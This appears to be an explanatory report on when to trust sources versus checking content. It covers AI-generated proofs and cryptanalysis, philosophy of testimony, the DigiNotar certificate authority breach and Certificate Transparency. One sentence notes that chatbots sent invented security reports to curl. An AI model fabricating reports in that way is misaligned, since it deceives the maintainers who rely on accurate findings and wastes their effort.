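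OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes a technique Anthropic is developing to formally verify existing software with AI. It reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that, during the work, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, verified the proofs.

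EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a guarantee that for 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee holds for a simplified model of one type of processor running Linux. It doesn't exclude other bugs, so a calendar library that returned 1 January for every input could meet it.

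People therefore have to check the specification, which defines what the program must do, and the model of the machine it runs on. These can be far shorter than the proof. For *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus write that the bottleneck is now writing good specifications rather than constructing proofs. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the Yang–Mills review supports their point.

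Even a correct specification does not cover everything a program depends on. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer fuzz-tested a verified compression program and found a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof did not cover.

### HAWK's two good years

Inspection can also reveal flaws in work that has a good reputation. HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, reports that finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

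Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Reducing a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 makes it about 18 billion billion times easier to break. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack recovered a secret key for HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge for attackers, in 3 hours and 42 minutes on one server. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition, according to the French article *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse*. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that the attack affected no system in use.

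People could accept this result without trusting Claude or Anthropic. The attack was hard to find but is easy to check, because anyone with a recovered key can use it to sign a message and see whether HAWK's own verification procedure accepts the signature.

HAWK's good record consisted of failed attempts to break it, which showed only that those particular experts couldn't do so in the time they had. Source-based trust can depend on the same kind of evidence. Anyone who authenticates a source by its digital signature relies on the signature scheme, and cryptographers trust a scheme mainly because capable people have tried and failed to break it.

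### Judging research proposals

No checker exists for research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave AI models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Someone flipping a coin would do at least as well as that model about 4% of the time. Since it was also the best of several models, the result is weak evidence that any of them had skill at the task.

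One likely reason for the contrast with mathematics is that developers can train a model on proofs by rewarding the ones a checker accepts. For proposals, the only quick feedback is expert opinion, and judging by the human figure, experts appear to differ on nearly a quarter of the pairs. *TASTE* also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed.

The first premise of the argument for source-based trust is therefore close to true for research proposals, since inspection only roughly separates good ones from bad ones. Even before AI, funding bodies had trouble predicting which projects would work. AI mainly increases the number of plausible proposals they have to read.

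### When to accept what one cannot check

Even when a proof has been checked by machine, most people rely on someone else's report that it passed. Kevin Buzzard, the Imperial College mathematician who writes the Xena blog, ran out of memory when he tried to check Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on his own computer. He succeeded only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

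David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), held that testimony deserves belief only because experience has shown that reports usually match the facts. He considered both the source and the content, weighing the witness's reliability against the improbability of the claim, so a very unlikely story needs a very reliable witness.

Thomas Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), replied that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. On his view, a listener may believe a speaker unless there is a reason for doubt. Reid pointed out that if trust came from experience, small children would be the most sceptical people, when in fact they are the most trusting. Coady, in *Testimony* (1992), further objected to Hume that nobody has personally checked enough reports to know that testimony is generally reliable, and that much of what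 people count as confirmation is itself testimony.

Reid's position gives less support for believing a chatbot than for believing a person, because it relies on a natural human tendency to tell the truth. A model's honesty depends on how its developers trained it, and the invented security reports sent to curl show that this training can fail badly. Hume's demand for evidence of reliability suits AI systems better, even if people can't apply it to everything they hear.

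In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to believe that an expert has it. He discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone and each of whom was a layperson on parts of the paper. He concluded that deferring to experts is sometimes more rational than thinking for oneself, because an amateur who insists on judging the evidence will often judge it badly.

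That still leaves the problem of which expert to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, listed five sources of evidence for a layperson who hears two experts disagree:

1. the arguments each expert gives, including how well each answers the other
2. whether further experts agree with one side
3. how people who can assess expertise rate each expert, including through credentials
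4. each expert's interests and biases
5. each expert's track record

Only an expert's arguments count as content. Credentials, interests and track records are facts about the source. Agreement among other experts is also evidence about the source, because a layperson sees their verdicts but can't repeat their examination. A track record also depends on checking content, since someone had to find out whether the earlier claims were true. In Goldman's example, an astronomer predicts an eclipse. A layperson may not be able to follow the calculation but can look on the day to see whether the eclipse happens.

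AI makes two of these kinds of evidence less useful. A layperson who can't follow an argument tends to judge it by how fluently the expert presents it and answers objections, and a language model can do both well for either side. Goldman warned that extra experts add little if they only repeat what another has said. Chatbots trained on much the same text may agree because they share a mistake. A layperson then has to rely more on credentials, interests and track records, which help only if the layperson knows who actually produced the output.

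## Certificate authorities and the DigiNotar breach

The second premise of the argument for source-based trust is that recipients can verify who issued something. Web browsers have done this on a large scale since the 1990s. When someone opens an encrypted website, the browser checks the site's name against a certificate from a certificate authority. The check is fast and usually right, but it depends on every authority the browser accepts. In 2011 an intruder at one small Dutch authority, DigiNotar, made certificates that let attackers pose as Google to users in Iran for almost a month.

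### How a browser verifies a website

When someone opens Gmail, Google's server sends the browser a certificate that contains the site's name, its public key, a start and end date, and a certificate authority's signature. The browser then makes five checks.

1. **Chain of signatures.** An authority rarely signs website certificates with its main key, called the root key. It uses the root key to sign a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs the website's certificate. The browser verifies each signature in turn until it reaches a root key in its root store, a list of accepted authorities that comes with the browser or the operating system.
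2. **Name.** The name in the certificate must match the address the user asked for. A certificate for \*.google.com covers mail.google.com and every other address of that form.
3. **Dates.** The certificate must not have expired.
4. **Revocation.** An authority can cancel a certificate early, for example after a theft of the secret key. The browser either asks the authority's server whether the certificate is still good or consults a list of cancelled ones.
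5. **Possession of the key.** Anyone can copy a certificate, so the server must also sign some fresh data with the matching secret key.

Before signing an ordinary certificate, the authority only has to check that the applicant controls the domain name, typically by asking them to place a code on the website or in the domain's DNS records. DNS is the system that translates domain names into numerical internet addresses.

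### Any authority, any name

Browsers usually accept a certificate for google.com from any authority in the root store, even one Google has never dealt with. A few authorities are restricted to certifying certain names, such as those under one country's domain, but most have no such limit. Choosing a careful authority therefore doesn't protect Google from carelessness at another.

The risk of at least one breach grows with the number of authorities. If 100 authorities each have an independent 0.1% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Over ten years it rises to 63%. These figures are only illustrative, and real breaches are not independent, because authorities may use the same software and attract the same attackers. If breaches cluster, there will be more years without a breach, but also some in which several authorities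 fail together.

Since 2017, certificate authorities have had to respect a DNS record in which a domain's owner can list the authorities allowed to certify it. This prevents some mistakes, but an intruder who controls an authority's servers can skip the check. Authorities also still make mistakes of their own. For example, the Croatian authority Fina issued certificates without permission for an address belonging to the internet company Cloudflare.

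### The break-in at DigiNotar

Dutch notaries founded DigiNotar in 1998. It issued certificates for websites, for legally binding electronic signatures and for government services. The security company Fox-IT investigated the breach, and its final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), reconstructs what happened.

DigiNotar kept its certificate servers in a room that staff could enter only with a hand scan and a PIN, but an intruder reached them over the network. The intruder broke into web servers at the edge of DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011, then moved through the office network and reached the protected part on 1 July. They first tried to create a certificate on 2 July, succeeded on 10 July, and eventually compromised all eight certificate servers. Prins (2011) reports in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, Fox-IT's interim report, that the servers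 belonged to a single Windows domain, so one username and a weak password gave access to all of them. The servers that Fox-IT examined had no antivirus software.

The intruder could sign certificates without stealing DigiNotar's secret keys. A separate hardware device stored the keys, and staff activated each one with a smartcard. While a key was active, anyone in control of the server could make the device sign a certificate. Some keys were evidently active for long periods, because the servers automatically used them to sign lists of revoked certificates.

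Fox-IT identified 531 rogue certificates, in names including Google, Facebook, Skype, the CIA and the Israeli intelligence service Mossad. The true number may be higher, because DigiNotar kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the logs. A log without suspicious entries therefore didn't prove that a server had issued only genuine certificates. The software may even have been able to produce rogue certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. Because of these uncertainties, nobody could cancel only the rogue certificates and keep the rest.

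DigiNotar discovered the problem on 19 July, when staff repaired a routine test that compared the certificates issued with the office records. They revoked the rogue certificates they could find, hired a security firm, and by the end of the month believed they had contained the breach. They had missed a certificate for \*.google.com. According to Prins, its serial number did not appear in the server's records.

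### Why the browser checks passed

To exploit the certificate, the attackers also had to divert people who were trying to reach Google. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attackers most likely did this by feeding false addresses to DNS servers. A user who typed the correct name would then have reached the attackers' machine, which presented the rogue certificate.

The browser found a valid chain to a root key in its store. The name matched, and the certificate did not expire until July 2013. The attackers held the secret key because they had obtained the certificate for their own key. Only revocation could have exposed them, and the browser relied on DigiNotar's server to report it. The server returned "good" for any serial number that DigiNotar had not revoked, including numbers missing from its records, as the technical standard then prescribed.

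Between 30 July and 29 August, DigiNotar's server reported 654,313 times, to 298,140 internet addresses, that the false Google certificate had not been revoked. About 95% of the requests came from Iran. Most of the other requests that Fox-IT sampled came from services that people use to hide their location or get around censorship. The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address and one person can use several. Some older browsers also did not check for revocation, so their users are missing from the count.

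The attackers could probably read the victims' email and copy the cookies that kept them logged in. With access to someone's email, they could also reset that person's passwords for other services. Fox-IT traced several of the intruder's connections to Iran but did not name a culprit in its report.

### The keys built into Chrome

Google had recently added a second check to Chrome for Google's own sites. *Public key pinning* (2011), a post on Google engineer Adam Langley's blog ImperialViolet, describes it. From version 13, Chrome contained a short list of public keys for most Google sites, including those of the authorities Verisign, Equifax and GeoTrust and one of Google's own. The certificate chain for any of these sites had to include a key from the list, so Chrome rejected a chain that ended at DigiNotar, even though DigiNotar was in the root store.

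This technique, called pinning, reduces the weakest-link problem. If only four of the 100 authorities in the earlier example can certify Google, the yearly chance that a breach will threaten Google's name falls from 9.5% to 0.4%.

On 28 August an Iranian Gmail user posted Chrome's warning on a Google support forum and asked what it meant. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day. Palmer (2011), who worked on Chrome, wrote in *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail*, a message to a web security mailing list, that pinning had uncovered the whole affair. Palmer added that Chrome did not let users click past the warning, so the attackers could block access to Google but not impersonate it.

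Pinning could expose DigiNotar because it did not depend on DigiNotar. The intruder controlled the machines that kept DigiNotar's records, which could have undermined even a better procedure for asking DigiNotar about its certificates. Chrome's pin list came from Google with the browser. Users still had to trust Google and needed a genuine copy of Chrome, but the intruder had no access to either.

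Even so, the discovery involved some luck. Users of other browsers saw no warning, and the pins covered few sites outside Google. In the same mailing-list discussion, Langley (2011) called built-in pins a "crappy, dangerous solution" that worked only because Google could update Chrome quickly. If a website changes to a key that is not on the list, the browser locks out the site's genuine visitors. Langley soon proposed another independent check, public logs of certificates, in ImperialViolet's *Certificate Transparency* (2011).

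### Removing an authority

Browser makers control the root stores, so they can punish an authority by removing it. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for removing DigiNotar permanently. The company had known about some of the false certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, even though some were for Mozilla's own site. Nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using them.

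Mozilla had treated another authority, Comodo, more leniently earlier that year. In March, intruders broke into two of Comodo's Italian partners and obtained nine certificates for names belonging to Google, Microsoft, Skype, Yahoo and others, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. Comodo reported the incident at once, and Mozilla blocked those certificates but continued to trust Comodo. A commenter on Mozilla's post agreed with this decision, since removing an authority that reports a breach would encourage others to hide theirs. Another replied that Comodo had failed before and had not properly fixed the cause.

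Even after removing DigiNotar's root, a browser could still build a valid chain to DigiNotar certificates because other authorities had signed some of its keys. Mozilla (2011) therefore issued a second update that explicitly blocked DigiNotar's root and several of its intermediate certificates. *More on DigiNotar Certificates, and September Bulletins* (2011) lists further DigiNotar certificates that Microsoft had to block because the authorities Entrust and GTE had signed them.

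The Dutch state's dependence on DigiNotar was the larger problem. The government first told Mozilla that its certificates came from a separate process and were safe, and Mozilla exempted them. Within days an audit contradicted this, and the government withdrew its assurance. In the early hours of 3 September the interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, announced on television that the state no longer trusted DigiNotar, and the government took over the company's operations.

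According to the trade magazine CIO, DigiNotar had issued 57,956 certificates in the Netherlands. Tax returns, the national login system DigiD and the vehicle registry used them. The government could replace website certificates within days, but those used for automatic communication between computers were harder to replace. The police, insurers and every other organisation connected to the vehicle registry had to change certificates at the same time, or the connections would fail. Courts told lawyers to file documents on paper. DutchNews' *Diginotar hack almost closed down government websites* (2011) cites a newspaper report that most government websites had come close to shutting down.

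The government therefore asked Microsoft to wait. *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise* (Forstrom, 2011) announced that Microsoft would hold back its update in the Netherlands for a week, although Dutch users could install it themselves. During that week, many Dutch computers kept accepting certificates from an authority that the government had publicly stopped trusting. Nico van Eijk, a professor of information law, questioned how the government had weighed continuity against security and pointed out that its takeover of DigiNotar lacked a clear legal basis (Computers & Law, 2013).

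Ministers told parliament that several sectors had suffered disruption but that no major uncontrollable problems had appeared. Fox-IT found no evidence that anyone had misused the government's certificates. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, about three weeks after the news broke, although its parent company had predicted that the breach would have minimal impact on the certificate business. The interior ministry later claimed €8.7 million for replacement certificates. Threatpost's *Dutch Government Asks for €8.7 to Reimburse Diginotar Debacle* reports that the bankruptcy trustee said there was very little left to seize.

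DigiNotar's collapse was a severe punishment, but it did not compensate the Iranian users, who had mostly never heard of the company and could not have chosen to avoid it. Its customers were the Dutch organisations that bought its certificates. A certificate authority's reputation with its customers may therefore do little to protect the people who rely on its honesty and care.

### Whether size protects an authority

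DigiNotar was small enough that browser makers could remove it with little disruption outside the Netherlands. Removing a large authority would cause much more. In March 2013, the authority GoDaddy had signed 26% of valid web certificates with a single key. A browser that suddenly rejected that key would have shown warnings on about a quarter of encrypted sites, and many users would have ignored the warnings or changed browsers.

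Two later cases show how browser makers deal with larger authorities. In 2015 Google discovered that Symantec, then one of the largest, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. HTML Goodies' *Google Chrome to Distrust Symantec-Issued Web Certificates* (2017) reports that the investigation eventually found more than 30,000 improperly issued certificates. Symantec disputed this and put the number at 127. After months of negotiation, Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a gradual removal to give websites time to replace their certificates. According to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, Chrome 65 rejected certificates issued after 1 December 2017, and Chrome 66 rejected those issued before June 2016, which Google considered the riskiest. Chrome 70 rejected the rest in October 2018, 19 months after Google's first proposal. By then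 Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

Entrust, one of the oldest authorities, had a long series of smaller failures, which Ristić (2024) traces back to 2020 in *Entrust in Trouble*. Google's security team, in a statement quoted in *Chrome’s Entrust Certificate Distrust*, complained of six years of broken rules and unkept promises to improve. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates from 12 November 2024. Chrome continued to accept older ones until they expired. Entrust's chief executive, Wilkinson (2024), in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, called the decision disappointing but said he understood what had led to it. Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, formerly Comodo CA, in early 2025.

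| Authority | What went wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Comodo, 2011 | Nine false certificates, reported at once | Browser makers blocked the certificates and kept the authority |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | At least 531 false certificates, concealed for weeks | Browser makers rejected all its certificates within days, with a short delay for Dutch services |
| Symantec, 2015–2018 | Improper issuance over several years | Chrome phased out all its certificates over 19 months |
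| Entrust, 2020–2024 | Repeated breaches of the rules | Chrome rejected new certificates after about four months' notice and let old ones expire |

These four cases can't show whether large authorities get gentler treatment because of their size, since the authorities also differed in their honesty and the danger they posed. DigiNotar had lost control of its servers, and attackers were using its certificates against real people. Nobody had shown that criminals were exploiting the mistakes at Symantec or Entrust, so a gradual removal was less dangerous. Comodo's intruders did get false certificates, but Comodo knew which ones they were.

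Browser makers removed Symantec and Entrust despite their size. Symantec's size probably gave it more time, since Google explicitly chose its schedule to limit disruption to websites. If an authority that large had suffered a breach like DigiNotar's, browser makers would have had to choose between exposing users to impostors and cutting them off from much of the web. Sudden removal is now less disruptive for websites that have set up automatic certificate replacement.

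### Valid certificates for dishonest sites

DigiNotar gave certificates to people who did not control the names on them. A more common problem is a fraudulent site with a correctly issued certificate. Someone who registers a name such as "mybank-login.example" controls that name and can get a certificate for it, often free and within minutes. The browser then correctly confirms that the user has reached mybank-login.example, but not that the site belongs to the user's bank.

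Phishers, who imitate trusted sites to steal passwords, adopted certificates quickly. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition, reported that the share of phishing sites with encrypted connections rose from 49% in the third quarter of 2018 to 84% in the last quarter of 2020. For years, security advice had told people to look for the padlock that browsers showed on encrypted connections. Google replaced Chrome's padlock with a neutral icon in 2023, after finding that only 11% of participants in a study understood exactly what the padlock meant.

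Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, argued against refusing certificates to suspicious sites in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* (2015). It wanted authorities to verify names and leave judgements about content to organisations that inspect it. An authority deals with a site when it issues a certificate and has little idea what the owner publishes afterwards, while search engines and browser makers scan pages continually and can warn users about bad ones.

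Extended-validation certificates were meant to tell users more about who was behind a website. Before issuing one, an authority has to check that the applicant is a legally registered organisation and that the person asking is authorised to act for it. Browsers used to show the organisation's name beside the address, often in green, so that users would notice if the name was missing or wrong.

In *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (2007), Jackson, Simon and colleagues asked 27 people to classify 12 websites as genuine or fraudulent. The browser's green extended validation label did not help participants recognise either of the two most effective attacks, a lookalike address and a fake browser window drawn inside a web page. Participants who had read a help file about the browser's security features were more likely to classify both real and fake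 sites as genuine.

A study with 27 participants could easily miss a modest benefit. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues at Google ran a much larger test for *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019). They removed the label for some Chrome users during ordinary browsing and compared their behaviour with that of users who still saw it. Most measures did not change. Chrome and Firefox moved the label out of the address bar later that year.

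A user who did read the label could still be misled. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained an extended-validation certificate for it. The payments company Stripe, Inc is registered in Delaware, and companies in different American states can have the same name. The registration cost $100 and the certificate $77, and the process took Carroll less than an hour. At the time, Apple's Safari browser showed only the company name, without the web address, so Carroll's site looked as though it belonged to the payments company. Comodo, the authority that issued the certificate, had verified accurate information about a real company, but it later revoked the certificate.

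Supporters of extended validation can reply that registering a company costs money and leaves a trail, so most criminals will prefer a free certificate. The label may be some evidence of honesty, but only for users who look at it and know which company they expect. An extended-validation certificate also depends on the issuing authority as much as any other certificate does. The intruder at DigiNotar also misused the company's extended-validation service, and the google.com certificate that exposed Symantec's problems was an extended-validation certificate.

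### Lessons for authorities that certify AI agents

If authorities come to certify AI agents, the weakest-link problem will return wherever any authority can vouch for any agent. A system could avoid much of it by letting each authority vouch only for agents whose operators have registered with it. Each authority would also need to keep its records where an intruder on its servers can't alter them, because a breach can make internal logs unreliable just when investigators need them, as happened at DigiNotar.

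AI agents could face the same problem as the Dutch vehicle registry, because they also communicate automatically and two parties may have to change certificates together. Anyone who relies on a certificate authority needs a replacement ready before that authority fails, or they will face the same pressure to keep accepting its certificates. DigiNotar's breach came to light because a person saw a strange warning and asked about it in public. If an agent merely retries a failed connection or switches to another supplier, an attack may go unnoticed. Its software would have to report such failures to someone who investigates them.

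The studies of browser labels carry over less well, because people overlook a company name in the address bar, whereas a program can compare a registration number on every connection. It could tell the Kentucky company from the Delaware one if someone had first given it the right number.

Deciding what to certify would also be harder. An authority can test whether an applicant controls a web address by asking them to post a code there. No equally simple test shows that an agent is competent or honest, and a fraudster's agent could hold a valid certificate. Removing an authority might not work as well as it did on the web, where a few browser makers can cut one off for almost everyone. If thousands of companies each decide which agent certificates to accept, an authority that some of them stopped trusting could stay in business with the rest.

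## Public logs of certificates

The main fix after DigiNotar was Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs where certificate authorities record the certificates they issue. Nobody can remove an entry from these logs unnoticed. A company can search them for certificates in its name that it never requested. The logs make false certificates visible but do not prevent them, so someone has to check them. Cloudflare, the internet company whose address Fina certified without permission, runs such logs but overlooked the certificates for a year and a half.

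### How a certificate gets into a log

Suppose the owner of example.com asks an authority for a certificate.

1. The authority drafts the certificate, in a form that browsers don't yet accept, and sends the draft to at least two logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to the log within a set time, typically 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the owner.
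4. When someone visits the site, the browser checks the signatures on the timestamps as well as the authority's signature. It rejects the certificate if there are too few timestamps.
5. Services called monitors download the new log entries and look for names that their users care about. A domain owner can run a monitor or use someone else's.

Chrome and Apple's software began requiring certificates to be logged in 2018. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) found that Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Safari and Brave all now enforce this requirement. The browsers with published policies require timestamps from two different log operators and accept only seven or eight operators. None of the browsers queries a log to check that it has added a certificate as promised, partly because the query would reveal which site the user is visiting.

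Log operators don't ask whether a domain's owner wanted the certificate. Li, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency* that an attacker can log a false certificate and browsers will then accept it. But logging the certificate makes it public. If browsers had required logging in 2011, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to publish the false certificate for Google's sites where Google could see it before using it. Google might have found it within a day or two, instead of learning about it weeks later from a user in Iran. Google would still have had to get the certificate revoked.

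### Proving that a certificate is in the log

Operators store certificates in a Merkle tree so that outsiders can check that an entry is in the log. Suppose a log contains eight certificates, A to H. The software hashes each certificate, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the last two steps until one hash is left.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Top | ABCDEFGH |
| Third | ABCD, EFGH |
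| Second | AB, CD, EF, GH |
| First | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H |

The operator signs and publishes the top hash. An auditor who has certificate C and wants to know whether the log contains it needs only three more hashes from the operator: D, AB and EFGH. The auditor then makes four calculations:

1. hash certificate C
2. combine the result with D to get CD
3. combine AB with CD to get ABCD
4. combine ABCD with EFGH to get the top hash

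If the result matches the signed top hash, C is in the log. To fake this proof, the operator would have to invent hashes that produce the same top hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of eight (2³) certificates needs three hashes and a log of a billion (slightly less than 2³⁰) needs 30. At the usual 32 bytes per hash, the proof for a billion certificates is 960 bytes, while the certificates would fill about six terabytes at the average size that Li and colleagues measured.

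A similar proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the top hash, ABCD, when the log contained only A to D. Once the log has eight entries, the operator sends EFGH, and the auditor checks that ABCD and EFGH combine to give the new top hash. If the operator had deleted or altered A in the meantime, the combined hash would not match the new top hash.

Both proofs work just as well for a false certificate as for a genuine one.

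### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The address 1.1.1.1 belongs to Cloudflare's public DNS service, which millions of devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina issued twelve certificates for it without permission. Fina told Cloudflare that it had been testing its own systems and had entered the address by mistake. One of the certificates names a fictional company, TEST D.D.

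Fina published the certificates in the logs. Cloudflare operates logs and runs a monitor that warns its customers about unauthorised certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives three reasons why Cloudflare missed Fina's certificates. Its monitor failed to send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Cloudflare also has so many names and certificates that its staff could not review every alert by hand, and it had not built good enough filters. Because the alerts were noisy, it had not switched them on for all of its own domains.

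Outsiders were the first to notice the problem, when someone posted about a possible unauthorised certificate on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare then received two reports through its channel for reporting security flaws, but its staff misjudged both. On 3 September, Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, told a public Mozilla mailing list that three of the certificates were still valid. Cloudflare responded about half an hour after its team saw that message. Microsoft, whose software accepted Fina's certificates, started blocking the unauthorised ones that evening, and Fina revoked the remaining ones the next morning.

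Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. To misuse one, an attacker would have needed its private key, a way to intercept traffic, and victims whose devices trusted Fina. Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's systems did not trust Fina by default. But a real attacker's certificate for 1.1.1.1 would not have triggered an alert at Cloudflare either.

The discovery also depended on Fina's decision to log the certificates. Browsers require proof of logging, but most DNS clients, the programs that contact services like 1.1.1.1, don't. An attacker could have kept the certificates out of the logs and still used them against those programs. Cloudflare calls the detection "a lucky one" and says it is working to extend the requirement to DNS clients.

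Once people knew about the problem, they could search the public record for Fina's other certificates. By the next day, they had found more that looked faulty, including one for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and two for names containing spaces. DigiNotar's investigators had no such record, only internal logs that the intruder had altered.

### How complete the monitors are

Few domain owners can read the logs themselves. Li and colleagues calculated that in 2018 even the smallest adequate set of logs grew by about 28 gigabytes a day. Most owners therefore rely on a monitor run by someone else. Dahlberg and Pulls (2017) object in *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* that this requires the kind of blind trust the logs were supposed to reduce.

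Li and colleagues searched five monitors for the certificates of 6,000 popular websites, and none of the monitors returned a complete set for every site. Kimura (2023), in *Reliability of Monitors*, asked a mailing list what could be done about such gaps. Andrew Ayer, the founder of the monitoring company SSLMate, replied by disputing the findings. He said the researchers had read only the first page of long results from his service and had counted some certificates that browsers would not accept. He also said they could not name any missing certificate that met the logging rules.

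Several of the same researchers ran a longer test, reported in *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024). They queried six monitors about almost 4,000 domains every day for 52 days in early 2020. For each monitor, they counted how many of the 964,050 certificates it left out at least once when it should have returned them, and how many it never returned.

| Monitor | Missed at least once | Never returned |
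|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0% |
| Google | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| SSLMate | 32.2% | 0% |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 53.7% |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 39.9% |

SSLMate's result supports Ayer, since his service eventually returned everything. Most of its misses came from searches that failed with an error message, so the user would have known something was wrong. The worst figures come largely from a few very large domains. Entrust's search stopped at 5,000 results, which accounts for most of its missing certificates but affected only 22 domains. The risk to the owner of an ordinary website with a dozen certificates was much smaller than the table's figures.

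But an attacker can look for a monitor's weakness. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, although domain names aren't, so someone who obtained a false certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" could have hidden it from anyone who searched Entrust for "www.facebook.com". Delays can also help an attacker, who may need only a few hours. Log operators usually add certificates within minutes, but crt.sh delayed showing some, nearly all of them by up to six days.

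Certificate Transparency has no built-in check on monitors. Sun and colleagues suggest programs that compare the results of several monitors and report differences. Dahlberg and Pulls propose that the log's software sort the names in each batch of new certificates and build an extra Merkle tree from the sorted list. A monitor could then prove to the owner of example.com that a batch contains nothing for that name by showing the two neighbouring entries between which it would have to appear. The scheme depends on a newer version of the logging standard, and Treitz and Künnemann know of no software that has adopted that version.

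### Who gets the blame

When a browser accepts a false certificate, the evidence should identify the culprits without implicating anyone innocent. To test whether it does, Treitz and Künnemann described the system in a formal language and used a program called Tamarin to search for attacks or prove that none exists. They assumed that nobody can break the cryptography.

Treitz and Künnemann found that plain Certificate Transparency meets this standard only if the logs are honest. A dishonest authority can issue a false certificate with timestamps from dishonest log operators, who never show the entry to monitors. The victim's browser accepts the timestamps as valid, the monitors find nothing suspicious, and nobody gets the blame. Because browsers require two timestamps, the authority needs two corrupt operators, but they can be any two. The system is therefore safe from this attack only if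 no two of the seven or eight operators would conspire. Treitz and Künnemann add that Google, which is itself one of the operators, in effect chooses the operators for every browser, since websites gain nothing from using a log that Chrome doesn't accept.

Chrome has a partial remedy called timestamp auditing. Users who opt in send Google a random sample of the certificates they encounter, and Google checks whether the logs contain them. If a certificate is missing after the promised time, the log operator's signature proves that the operator broke its promise. Google also has the certificate, signed by the authority, so the authority can be held responsible too. Treitz and Künnemann proved that auditing removes the need for honest logs, but only for the certificates that Google audits.

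If Chrome checks each certificate with probability p, and an attacker shows false certificates to n users, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose, for illustration, that p is 1 in 10,000. Chrome would almost certainly detect an attack on 300,000 people, about the number of addresses affected in Iran in 2011, but would have only a 1% chance of detecting an attack on 100 dissidents. These checks also give Google part of the participants' browsing history.

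Another proposal, called gossip, would reveal less about users. Their browsers would share only the signed top hashes they had received from logs. This would expose a log operator who showed different versions of the log to different people, because the hashes would be inconsistent. But Treitz and Künnemann proved that holding authorities to account still requires honest logs, even with gossip. A top hash doesn't contain the missing certificate, so a monitor can show that the log operator cheated but not whether an authority issued anything false. Browser makers never adopted gossip.

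Even with auditing, a dishonest monitor could receive a false certificate and ignore it. Treitz and Künnemann sketch a fix in which monitors give users signed receipts, but nobody has developed it into a full proposal.

### A reader who knows the answer

All these proofs assume that the monitor knows which certificates are false. This assumption is reasonable on the web because a domain's owner knows which certificates it requested. Cloudflare needed no special expertise to recognise Fina's certificates as unauthorised once it had seen them.

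*Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) notes that auditors can produce irrefutable evidence of a log's misbehaviour, such as a deleted entry, but nobody can conclusively prove from the logs that a certificate is false. A false certificate has the same format as a genuine one and a valid signature, so no calculation can tell them apart, and everyone except the domain owner has to rely on the owner's word.

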